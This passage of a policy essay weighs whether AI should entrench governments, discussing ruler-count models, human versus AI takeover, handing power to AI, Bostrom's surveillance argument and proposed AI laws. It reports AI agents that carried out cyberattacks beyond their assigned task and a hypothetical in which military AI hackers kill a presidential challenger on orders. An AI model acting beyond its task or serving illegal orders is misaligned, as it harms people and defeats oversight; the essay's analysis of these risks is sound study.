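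In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to conduct experiments in living, because practice is the best test of which ways of life are worth having. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports a related argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society gains when some people explore unusual moral visions, because a few of these may turn out to be real advances, though most will be mistaken. Small places can run such experiments and let others see the results. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, while it was still a territory, and more than a dozen states had followed by 1920, when the Constitution extended the right to the whole country. An AI system enforcing the election laws of 1868 would have prevented Wyoming's experiment.

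Open argument requires people whom the powerful can't ignore. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a ruler surrounded by yes-men who depend on him completely. A critic with some power of her own can keep disagreeing, and she can pay to develop a rare moral view into its most convincing form, which matters if that view contains an insight everyone else has missed.

These losses depend on what a government entrenches. If AI permanently enforced free speech, fair elections and the right to live differently, most ways of correcting mistakes would survive. P4 is therefore much stronger when applied to office-holders and particular values than to the procedures for changing them.

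### One ruler or many

The more people hold power, the more likely it is that at least one of them has values that would lead towards a near-best future. If 10% of people have such values, a single ruler chosen at random has a 10% chance of having them. With ten random rulers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With fifty, it is 99.5%.

How much this helps depends on what a minority with sound values can achieve. Let *f* be the share of power they hold. If power is spread across the whole population, *f* is 0.1. If a single ruler is chosen at random, *f* has a 10% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. The table compares the average value of the future if that value equals *f*, the square root of *f*, or *f* squared.

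| Value of the future | One random ruler | Ten random rulers | Power spread across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| √*f* | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| *f*² | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If value equals *f*, the number of rulers makes no difference on average, though having a single ruler is riskier. The square root of *f* fits a world with plenty of trade, where a minority with a tenth of the power can get nearly a third of the value, perhaps because it wants distant galaxies that hardly anyone else does. In that world, dividing power among ten rulers provides most of the benefit of spreading it across everyone.

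The square fits a world where people with sound values achieve little unless they hold most of the power, because others can outvote them, threaten them or spoil what they build. In that world, a single ruler does better than spreading power. In an extreme version, where nothing good happens without a majority, spreading power gives no value and the random ruler still gives 0.1. So the case for spreading power depends on institutions that protect trade and minorities, which putting more people in charge doesn't by itself provide.

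The share *f* can also rise or fall over time if power is spread out and people can argue freely. In the world of the square, raising *f* to 0.32 through persuasion would match the random ruler, and raising it further would do better.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* builds a more detailed model. A few people have the right values and would devote most of their resources to them. Some rivals want the same distant resources for incompatible purposes, and everyone else is satisfied with nearby resources. If one person in 10,000 has the right values and another one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected share of the possible value achieved is 0.01% with a single randomly chosen ruler, about 1% with a hundred rulers, about 43% with 10,000, and very nearly 50% with a million. Adding more rulers after that doesn't help, because the rivals still take half the distant resources.

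More people in power also means a higher chance of including someone who would destroy everything if he could. Once this model accounts for such people, the gains from adding rulers stop at around 10,000. The overall conclusion is that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best, and perhaps more once fairness and other omitted considerations are included. These figures depend heavily on guesses. The estimate of how common the right values are ranges from one person in four to one in a million, and if one in four is right, a few dozen rulers would be enough.

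### Rulers are not random draws

People who gain absolute power usually want it badly, and they have to defeat others who want it too. If Caplan is right that revolutions reward bloodthirsty risk-takers, the winners are probably worse than average. Suppose 10% of people have sound values, and people without them are five times as likely to seize power. The chance that the ruler has sound values is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 5), or about 2%.

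Evidence on dictators' personalities points the same way. *Was Saddam Hussein Like Adolf Hitler?* (Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal, 2007) asked 11 Iraqis who had lived under Saddam to complete a personality questionnaire about him. Their answers suggested strong sadistic, paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic traits. *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, 2020) found that experts rated autocrats as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than other politicians, and as more narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian.

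Neither study is very strong. Saddam's victims had good reason to describe him harshly, and experts who know that a leader jails his opponents may infer an unpleasant personality from that alone. Both studies also leave open whether such people seek power or power makes people worse. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) addressed this by randomly varying how much power people had in laboratory games. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Playing a game for small sums is very different from ruling a country, but the result suggests that the problem isn't only which people gain power.

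A small ruling group is unlikely to be a random sample either. Ten officials from the same party, or ten founders of the same company, may share one outlook. The chance that at least one of them has sound values would then be much closer to 10% than to 65%. Forethought considers this one of the model's most serious limitations, especially for very small groups.

Elections attract ambitious people, as coups do, but a candidate has to be acceptable to millions of voters to win and can later be voted out. The evidence on dictators is therefore a poor guide to how a Danish prime minister would behave, but it is much more relevant to what might happen if AI helped a leader escape the next election.

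### When change is for the worse

Some changes have made things worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. If AI had locked in the farming practices of 1900, it might have spared billions of animals miserable lives. The United States also imprisons a far larger share of its people than it did in 1970. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people easily overlook moral decline, because pointing it out often means defending an opinion that has become unpopular.

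Suppose a society can get a moral question right or wrong. In an open society, let *a* be the chance in each generation that a wrong answer gives way to the right one, and *b* the chance that the right answer gives way to a wrong one. Over the long run, the society is right *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If today's answer has probability *q* of being right, entrenching it gives the society probability *q* of being right for ever. Entrenchment therefore does better on that question only if *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

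If corrections happen in 10% of generations and relapses in 2%, an open society is right 83% of the time, so we would need to be more than 83% sure of today's answer before entrenching it. If relapses are as common as corrections, we would need to be only 50% sure. Someone who thinks abolishing slavery was right, and that later generations might bring it back, has a good case for entrenching the ban on slavery. But entrenching a whole government fixes its answers to every question, including those it probably gets wrong and those nobody has asked yet.

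It is hard to estimate *a* and *b*, partly because each generation counts changes towards its own opinions as corrections. The past may also be a poor guide, since many past corrections came about because the victims organised, went on strike and argued their case. People kill around 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Designers could also build digital minds that never complain. On such questions *a* could be very low even in a free society, but it would be lower still under a ruler who didn't let anyone complain on behalf of chickens or digital minds.

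An open society can also entrench a rule later, when it knows more. This favours waiting, unless someone worse is likely to entrench something else first.

### Could open competition be worse?

Entrenchment might protect good values from competition. A society that spends everything on growth and weapons will eventually outgrow one that spends part of its income on art, leisure and caring for the old. If they start out equal and the first grows by 3% a year while the second grows by 2.7%, the first will be about 18 times as large after a thousand years. Karnofsky's aggressive societies could fill most of the galaxy this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill say such competition could prevent a great future even if nearly everyone agreed on what to aim for. They also worry about ideas that spread because they are catchy and hard to abandon, whether or not they are true.

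A government that nobody could challenge could stop this. But it would probably have won its position by being good at competing for power, so entrenching it now could preserve the results of the process that people feared. As an alternative, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that future people may understand these pressures well enough to agree on limits. For example, they could agree not to race each other for territory while still letting each society change its rulers and laws.

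Such limits also have drawbacks. Forethought describes a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls and the loss of diversity would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as the government lasted. Compared with a future that had neither the risk nor the government, the expected value would be 95% with the government and 99% without it, so accepting the risk would be better. If the risk were 10%, the expected value without the government would fall to 90%, and the government would be the better choice.

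### A ruler with wise advisers

The most hopeful reply to P4 is that an entrenched ruler with very capable AI might be much better than past dictators. Stalin had reason to fear his colleagues, and Mao's officials told him that harvests were good while people starved. A ruler with an AI army would have little to fear, and honest AI could tell him exactly what was happening. He could also be generous with almost no sacrifice. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and he kept 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still be ten times what the world produces today. Over several centuries, he could discuss ethics with advisers wiser than any philosopher and change his mind as often as he liked.

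This is a good reason to expect that a secure ruler who is not sadistic would let people live in comfort. It is a weaker reason to expect a near-best future, because he would also have to want to find out what is best and then do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a ruler to someone buying a birthday present for his partner. The buyer might suspect that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but he would probably buy the present anyway. A ruler could favour his religion or nation in the same way. He could also avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind.

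Wise advice may also take time to work. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If he is right, a ruler might have to live with a new idea for decades before it changed him. He would have that time, but might settle the most important questions, such as who owns the stars, in his first few years.

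Having equals who challenge him would help a sole ruler more than most things. Forethought expects that going from one ruler to somewhere between ten and a hundred would bring most of this benefit, provided the rulers talk to each other and disagree. That is far fewer rulers than trade seems to need, so even a modest sharing of power could improve how rulers think.

Parliaments and voters could have wise AI advisers too. If good advice raised the share of people with sound values from 10% to 30%, a single random ruler would have a 30% chance of having sound values, and a random group of ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one person who does.

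## The case for keeping present governments in power

A bad government can still be better than whatever would replace it, so defenders of entrenchment have a reason to dispute P5, the claim that the realistic alternatives leave more room for improvement.

Defenders of present governments may want them to stay in charge while people develop AGI, or may want them to become almost impossible to remove. A reason for the first is often no reason for the second. For example, the danger of changing leaders during a crisis is a reason to keep a government until the crisis ends, but not to keep it permanently.

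### What might replace them

The table compares five possible replacements. People in autocracies would generally lose less, because they have less say in government now.

| Replacement | What people in a democracy would lose | What people in an autocracy would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Self-government, and possibly their lives | The hope of self-government, and possibly their lives |
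| AI that people trust and put in charge | The power to remove whoever governs | Little at first, but perhaps the chance of ever winning that power |
| A company | Elections that decide who rules | Perhaps little, since they didn't choose their present ruler either |
| A new group that seizes power | Elections and independent courts | Anything from nothing to their lives, depending on the group |
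| Disorder | Safety, public services and the rule of law | Safety and public services, but also the secret police |

Fear of rule by misaligned AI is a major reason for wanting strong governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told the prime minister in November 2026 that present safety methods have "significant limitations". It added that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

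### Would a human dictator be worse than AI?

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares AI that has taken over the world with a person who has used AI to do the same. Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution favoured selfishness in people whenever they could get away with it, whereas companies train AI to be honest, patient and kind, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than any parent or court can watch a person's.

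Even if the average AI has better values than the average person, an AI that seizes power could have worse values than a person who does. Suppose nine in ten AI systems score 8 out of 10 for their values and the tenth scores 0, while half of people score 6 and the other half score 3. The average AI scores 7.2 and the average person 4.5. But if only the worst of each kind seize power, the AI ruler scores 0 and the human ruler scores 3. Davidson draws a graph with a similar result. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but we know so little about future AI that its values could turn out far worse than we expect.

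He then gives reasons to think the graph is too gloomy about AI. Training might fail to make an AI obey people but still give it fairly good values, so a takeover would be stronger evidence of disobedience than of bad goals. The people most likely to seize power are also unusually ruthless, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which AI probably wouldn't be. But companies may train future AI mostly on tasks such as writing software, with automatic rewards for getting results. AI trained this way might care mainly about making progress and saving time, and it could fill the future with activity worth almost nothing to people.

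In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he calls the piece a rough research note. One commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong recalled that several people there had already considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson's high opinion of today's AI also dates from January 2025. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that in 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. The attacks weren't acts of cruelty, but they suggest that an AI's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to how it will act when working alone.

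Davidson compares misaligned AI with a person who has seized the whole world, so the comparison gives us no reason to prefer misaligned AI to the government of Denmark. But it does weaken the defence of autocrats that says a secure dictator would at least be better than AI that nobody controls. Neither the dictator nor the AI would have to listen to anyone, so there would be little room for improvement under either.

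### Handing decisions to AI on purpose

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give power to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei think humanity will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains its AI, Claude, to preserve human control.

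NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a bad idea". He compared it to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts that claim, but thinks that even if it is true, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang also oppose a handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Altman called curing cancer in return for all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch". In late 2024, Amodei had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people, though he could have predicted this without wanting it.

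Amodei also distinguishes AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction works well for cars but less well for governments, which govern mostly through tasks such as assessing taxes, recommending prison sentences and drafting budgets. AI might take over these tasks one at a time. Ministers would still sign everything, but after a few years they might not understand the work well enough to disagree with it.

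The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the executives have no real alternative to offer. He argues that every plan he knows for a world with superintelligence either amounts to a handover or is at least as bad, so the only good alternative is not to build superintelligence. That may be too pessimistic. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but even he thinks the present path won't achieve this.

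Handing power to AI would be more attractive in an autocracy than in a democracy. A North Korean has no real vote to give up, and AI that cared about her welfare would probably govern her better than her present rulers do, but a Dane would lose the power to replace his government. If the AI turned out to be less trustworthy than it seemed, neither could reverse the decision, whereas people who refuse a handover today can still agree to one later.

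Winning this argument wouldn't by itself strengthen any government, even temporarily. "Human control" could mean control by Xi Jinping as easily as by Danish voters. Amodei more specifically wants democratic processes to decide, but a government could still use the fear of a handover as an excuse to entrench itself, which people couldn't reverse either.

### Companies, new rulers and disorder

Companies have ruled countries before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei mentions the East India Company and worries that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of very capable AI. The company governed much of India until 1858, when Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown after a rebellion. Parliament could do this because the company depended on British law and British troops, but a company with its own AI army might depend on neither.

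Few people openly want a company to rule, though many want companies to be free of government control. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't let governments dictate how fast innovators can work. This is compatible with democracy as long as the government can still enforce its laws against the companies. It would be harder to tell whether the government could do so once the companies had much better AI than the police.

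A group that seized power in a democracy would probably end the elections that could remove it. In an autocracy, the result would depend on who took power. Iranians who overthrew the Shah in 1979 got another autocracy, while Syrians have become somewhat freer since their ruling dynasty fell. People with a terrible government may reasonably prefer to take this risk, and entrenchment would deny them the chance. AI also makes the risk greater, since the winners would inherit the old government's surveillance system and drones, and might never lose them.

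Disorder leaves plenty of room for change, but almost nobody prefers it for long. Reformers can achieve little if armed gangs control the roads.

P5 is therefore easier to defend for autocracies than for democracies. When an autocracy falls, something better sometimes follows. If a democracy falls, most of the replacements in the table would leave less room for improvement, and disorder would make improvement hard. But the table leaves out the most obvious alternative to an entrenched democracy, which is a democracy that its voters can still change. To defeat P5, a defender of entrenchment has to show that this kind of democracy is unlikely to last or too dangerous to keep.

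### Security

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably no longer exist.

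We can turn Bostrom's hypothesis into an argument for keeping present governments:

1. If invention continues, some technology will probably make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Those conditions are limited policing, limited global governance, and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
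3. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and changing people's motives wouldn't be enough.
4. Protection therefore requires extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both.
5. Present governments should keep their power so that they can provide this protection.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The fifth step isn't his, and he treats the first as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

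Bostrom's case for the third step is strong. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 8,000 such people. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would need only a handful of users to cause a catastrophe. As a solution, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

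A government able to stop any citizen from building a bomb could also stop any citizen from organising an opposition. Bostrom agrees that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the government might never allow experiments that would reveal a better way. He doesn't say whether the benefits of stronger policing and global governance outweigh these dangers.

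His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, and not the power to stop strikes or satire. Engineers might be able to build surveillance that works only when several independent bodies approve and that shows investigators only what they need to see. In a democracy, those bodies could include a court and an opposition party, but an autocrat could appoint all of them, and the safeguard would then achieve very little.

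Temporary powers might also come too late. Bostrom warns that after someone publishes a dangerous discovery, governments could have only days or even hours to respond, so they would need to build the system beforehand. If the danger never ended, they would need to keep it forever. This is the best security argument for permanent powers. But a permanent police force can serve successive elected governments, as Denmark's does. The argument therefore supports lasting institutions, but offers little guidance on who should run them.

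Bostrom's argument offers even less support for a world in which each government only secures itself at home. Some of the dangers he describes come from states. For example, a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, and better control of citizens wouldn't prevent the resulting war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

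### Many competing AI systems

In *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam proposes nearly the opposite remedy. He thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI, so he wants many companies to compete, anyone to be able to run open models, and people to use each AI system to check the others. Naam, a technologist and novelist, was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books.

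Naam argues that powerful institutions often describe a threat to themselves as a threat to everyone. He compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church needed full control of the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books. Within twenty years, Martin Luther was using them against Rome.

Naam expects software attacks to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools quickly. In the long term, he thinks defenders will have the advantage if they all have good AI. He notes that many attackers already trick closed commercial models into helping them, so banning open models wouldn't stop those attacks.

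This is convincing for software, since a program's owner can fix a flaw within hours, but less so for biology, because people can't fix a weakness in their lungs that quickly. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, thousands of well-equipped defenders might still fail to stop it. AI systems trained in similar ways could also share faults and miss them in each other. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about what technology will make possible, which nobody can settle yet.

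Competing AI systems would be most useful in democracies, where citizens can act on what they learn from them. An autocracy could ban them, as the Pope tried to restrict printing, and would have much better means of enforcement than he had. If Naam is right about the dangers, a democracy with many AI systems leaves more room for improvement than any of the five replacements in the table.

### Legitimacy

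The argument from legitimacy would hold even if AI posed no danger. People should have a say in who rules them. Elections give them that say, but nobody elected Anthropic's board or Claude. Elected governments therefore have a right to decide how AI changes society, and companies and AI don't, even if a company or an AI would decide more wisely. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, relies on this idea in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* when he says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

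Most people don't live under a freely elected government. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on how to keep AI under human control, but its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. If free elections give a government its right to control AI, those three governments lack that right. They may still be able to keep order, which is worth something to their people, but that supports their control of AI on grounds of security rather than elections.

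Even an elected government has the right to control AI only for a time and within limits. In September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But Americans elected him to an office whose holder must obey the courts and leave at the end of a term. A president who used AI to escape those limits would destroy the legitimacy that justified giving the office control of AI. An American election also can't justify a global hegemon, because Americans can't consent on behalf of Brazilians.

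Voters might choose entrenchment themselves. Suppose 80% of Danes voted to make their present government permanent. Most of today's Danes would have consented, but Danes born in 2060 would have to obey that government without ever having a say. Legitimacy is therefore as good a reason to avoid making any elected government permanent as it is to let elected governments control AI now.

### Lasting liberal democracy as protection

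Some people would make democracy itself last, to keep out anything worse. The argument has four steps:

1. Liberal democracies can find and correct many of their own mistakes.
2. They can also collapse, and AI could make whatever replaces them permanent.
3. AI could instead enforce the rules of a liberal democracy against anyone who tried to end it.
4. Democracies should therefore use AI to make those rules last.

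Amodei's essay, published in June 2026, makes several practical proposals of this kind. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, which would not blindly follow orders, and judges might hold an off switch. The United States would ban the use of these weapons at home. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Abroad, democracies would share chips, defend one another and deny chips to their adversaries, while each kept full authority over its own affairs.

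The argument's strength depends on how likely democracy is to collapse and how much change the protected rules still allow. Suppose that a democracy voters can change will achieve 30% of the achievable value if it survives, but only 5% if a permanent dictatorship replaces it. Suppose also that entrenching all its present laws and policies would guarantee 20%. Entrenchment is then the better choice only if the chance of collapse is above 40%.

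Now suppose AI protects only free speech, fair elections and independent courts, and leaves everything else to the voters. If this guarantees 28%, it is the better choice whenever the chance of collapse is above 8%. The figures are invented, but they show why protecting a few procedures is much easier to justify than protecting a whole government.

For an autocracy that achieves only 5%, the same comparison gives no reason for entrenchment, because a dictatorship that replaced it would do no worse. An autocrat could reply that misaligned AI or disorder would be worse. That may be true, but guarding against those dangers doesn't require making him impossible to replace.

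The main objection is that somebody has to control the AI that protects elections. That leader could use it to end elections, and could call every opponent a threat to democracy. The recent concentration of power in the US presidency suggests that this danger is real even in long-established democracies. Choosing what to protect is also risky. If Switzerland had permanently protected its election rules in 1950, Swiss women might never have won the vote.

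A coalition of democracies would give people living in autocracies little direct protection. It might stop their rulers from conquering other countries, but it wouldn't remove those rulers from power, and fear of the coalition could lead them to tighten their control. Amodei hopes that the benefits of membership will persuade them to accept the coalition's standards, which include rejecting repression by AI. Trade might persuade some rulers to join, but one who expects to lose power without repression has a strong reason to stay out.

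### Coordination

Several AI companies say they want to go slower, but each has reason to fear that the others won't. A law can bind them all, and only a state can pass and enforce one. According to The Indian Express, Amodei says that some useful voluntary agreements between companies are also legally difficult without government support. An international slowdown would require governments to sign treaties and admit inspectors. So if the world needs to slow AI down, it needs working governments for at least as long as the danger lasts.

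Governments that have the power to slow AI down may not use it. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The executives may have had commercial motives, and supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Still, the leaders of the two most important states, one of them a democracy, were less willing to slow down than the companies were. Their rivalry is also one of the main reasons for the AI race.

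This argument supports keeping states able to act, but it doesn't require keeping their present leaders. A state whose leader won't slow down might coordinate better under a new leader.

### Amodei's plan to block risky training

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for a law on companies that build the most capable AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. These powers go considerably further than his June proposal, which would have let governments block only a model's deployment.

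Each wait would be temporary, but the agency could keep imposing new ones until Congress repealed the law. The plan limits this power. Regulators would have to follow clear procedures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). States could pass stricter laws, and people could still sue companies for harm caused by carelessness, as Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes with approval. Power over AI would therefore be spread among federal regulators, states and courts, and voters could remove a president as easily as before.

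In a democracy with independent courts, the plan would strengthen the state for the long term without entrenching the people in office. The main danger is that a president could use it selectively, by having regulators approve the models of helpful companies and block those of critics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may punish a company for refusing its terms. The plan also applies to companies, so the government might need a separate law to restrain its own AI. China has no independent courts to enforce such limits, so the same powers would give the Communist Party more control there.

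Some critics think the plan would do more to protect companies than to strengthen governments. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block only models that posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that companies would keep taking dangerous risks, but with official approval. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside evaluators but warns against concentrating oversight in a few companies. The agency Amodei suggests for setting safety thresholds gets only about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press, so for now it is more likely to be too weak than too strong.

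Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. Governments would have to enforce the ban indefinitely, and as computing gets cheaper, they might have to monitor ever smaller machines. The ban could therefore increase state power more, and for longer, than Amodei's plan would. But if it applied to governments too, it would deny them the most powerful tool for entrenching themselves.

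### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposal would give governments less new power. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails at its November 2027 summit. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' work. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

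G20 agreements aren't normally legally binding, so a later government could abandon this compact. Burnham's principle that people must always control AI is meant to be permanent, but it doesn't specify which people. Blaze Media worries that international rules on AI could bring foreign restrictions on speech into the United States. American courts could strike down such restrictions, so the compact would be a bigger problem for people without independent courts.

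A dictatorship could fully meet the first three guardrails. Its AI would obey, its developers would report every accident, and outside experts would confirm that the systems were safe. The police could then use those systems to find and arrest protesters. The dictator could get around the fourth guardrail by claiming that the protesters were the bad actors. To protect them, the compact would have to limit how governments use AI against their own people, but the governments that most need this limit would be the least likely to sign.

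## Making power stable while leaving room for change

A government could use AI to make coups and stolen elections almost impossible while leaving voters free to replace every minister and nearly every law. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution like this might be good. It would be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. P4 has little force against such an institution.

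Finnveden and colleagues also think that protecting nothing from change would be dangerous. If there is a fixed chance each year that somebody locks in bad values, somebody almost certainly will eventually. People who want to keep the future open may therefore have to make a few things very hard to change.

### Jefferson, Madison and Popper

In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He used a mortality table to calculate that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He therefore thought every law and constitution should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults who could have agreed to it would be gone.

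Jefferson thought laws should expire automatically, even though the living can repeal any law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal much harder than it sounds. These obstacles don't stop a law from expiring on its own.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written five months later, Madison worried that a constitution with an end date would lose the respect that comes with age, stir up new factions and perhaps leave the country without a government for a time. He also thought the living owe something to the dead, who improved the land and sometimes borrowed money to fight off invaders. If all property laws lapsed together, he expected a violent struggle over what replaced them. He preferred to assume that people consent to the laws they don't oppose, though he still called Jefferson's principle a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

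They disagreed partly about what should happen when nobody can agree. Suppose three bodies must all approve any new law, repeal or renewal, and each independently has a 70% chance of approving a sensible one, so that all three approve it 34% of the time. Under ordinary rules, where a law stands until it is repealed, a bad law has a 34% chance of repeal. If laws expire unless renewed, as Jefferson proposed, a good law has the same 34% chance of surviving. Expiry dates therefore suit powers that are more dangerous to keep than to lose, such as emergency powers, but are a poor fit for the right to vote.

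In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) complained that political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. He wanted them to ask how a state can let people get rid of bad rulers without violence. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority dismiss the government. He thought this was the best method anyone had found, though he didn't think majorities are usually right. He also thought no majority should be able to abolish this method.

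For a government that runs on AI, Popper's test is whether the AI in the police and army would obey the winner after the government lost an election. A country could hold honest elections for decades without finding out, if no losing government tried to stay in power.

### Expiry dates

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions end automatically unless people reauthorise them. It recommends this most strongly for questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

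Its main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. A treaty on AGI might attract members in the same way, since a country that got a poor bargain would know when it could ask for a better one.

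Years may be the wrong unit for a law's time limit, however. If AI made research forty times faster, a 20-year law would last through 800 years of progress at today's pace. Forethought suggests that a law could instead end after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. Somebody would have to measure that work honestly, but governments might hide some of their computers.

Jefferson's argument also fails if people stop dying, because the adults who agreed to a law would always be there. Forethought answers that, over long enough periods, we should treat a person's later self as a different person. A man who voted for a law 300 years ago may have as little in common with his present self as with a great-grandson.

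Expiry dates on laws can fail because everyone with a stake in a law may spend heavily to influence its renewal, or because renewal may become a formality. In the worst case, the law changes who votes on its renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and their parliament renewed it.

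### AI that puts the law above its leader

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for a government. The paper contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt the person it serves.

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the difference with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to a challenger, so she secretly orders the military's AI hackers to kill him. They take over his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreigners. Palmer never has to ask human officers, who might refuse, as soldiers must when an order is plainly criminal.

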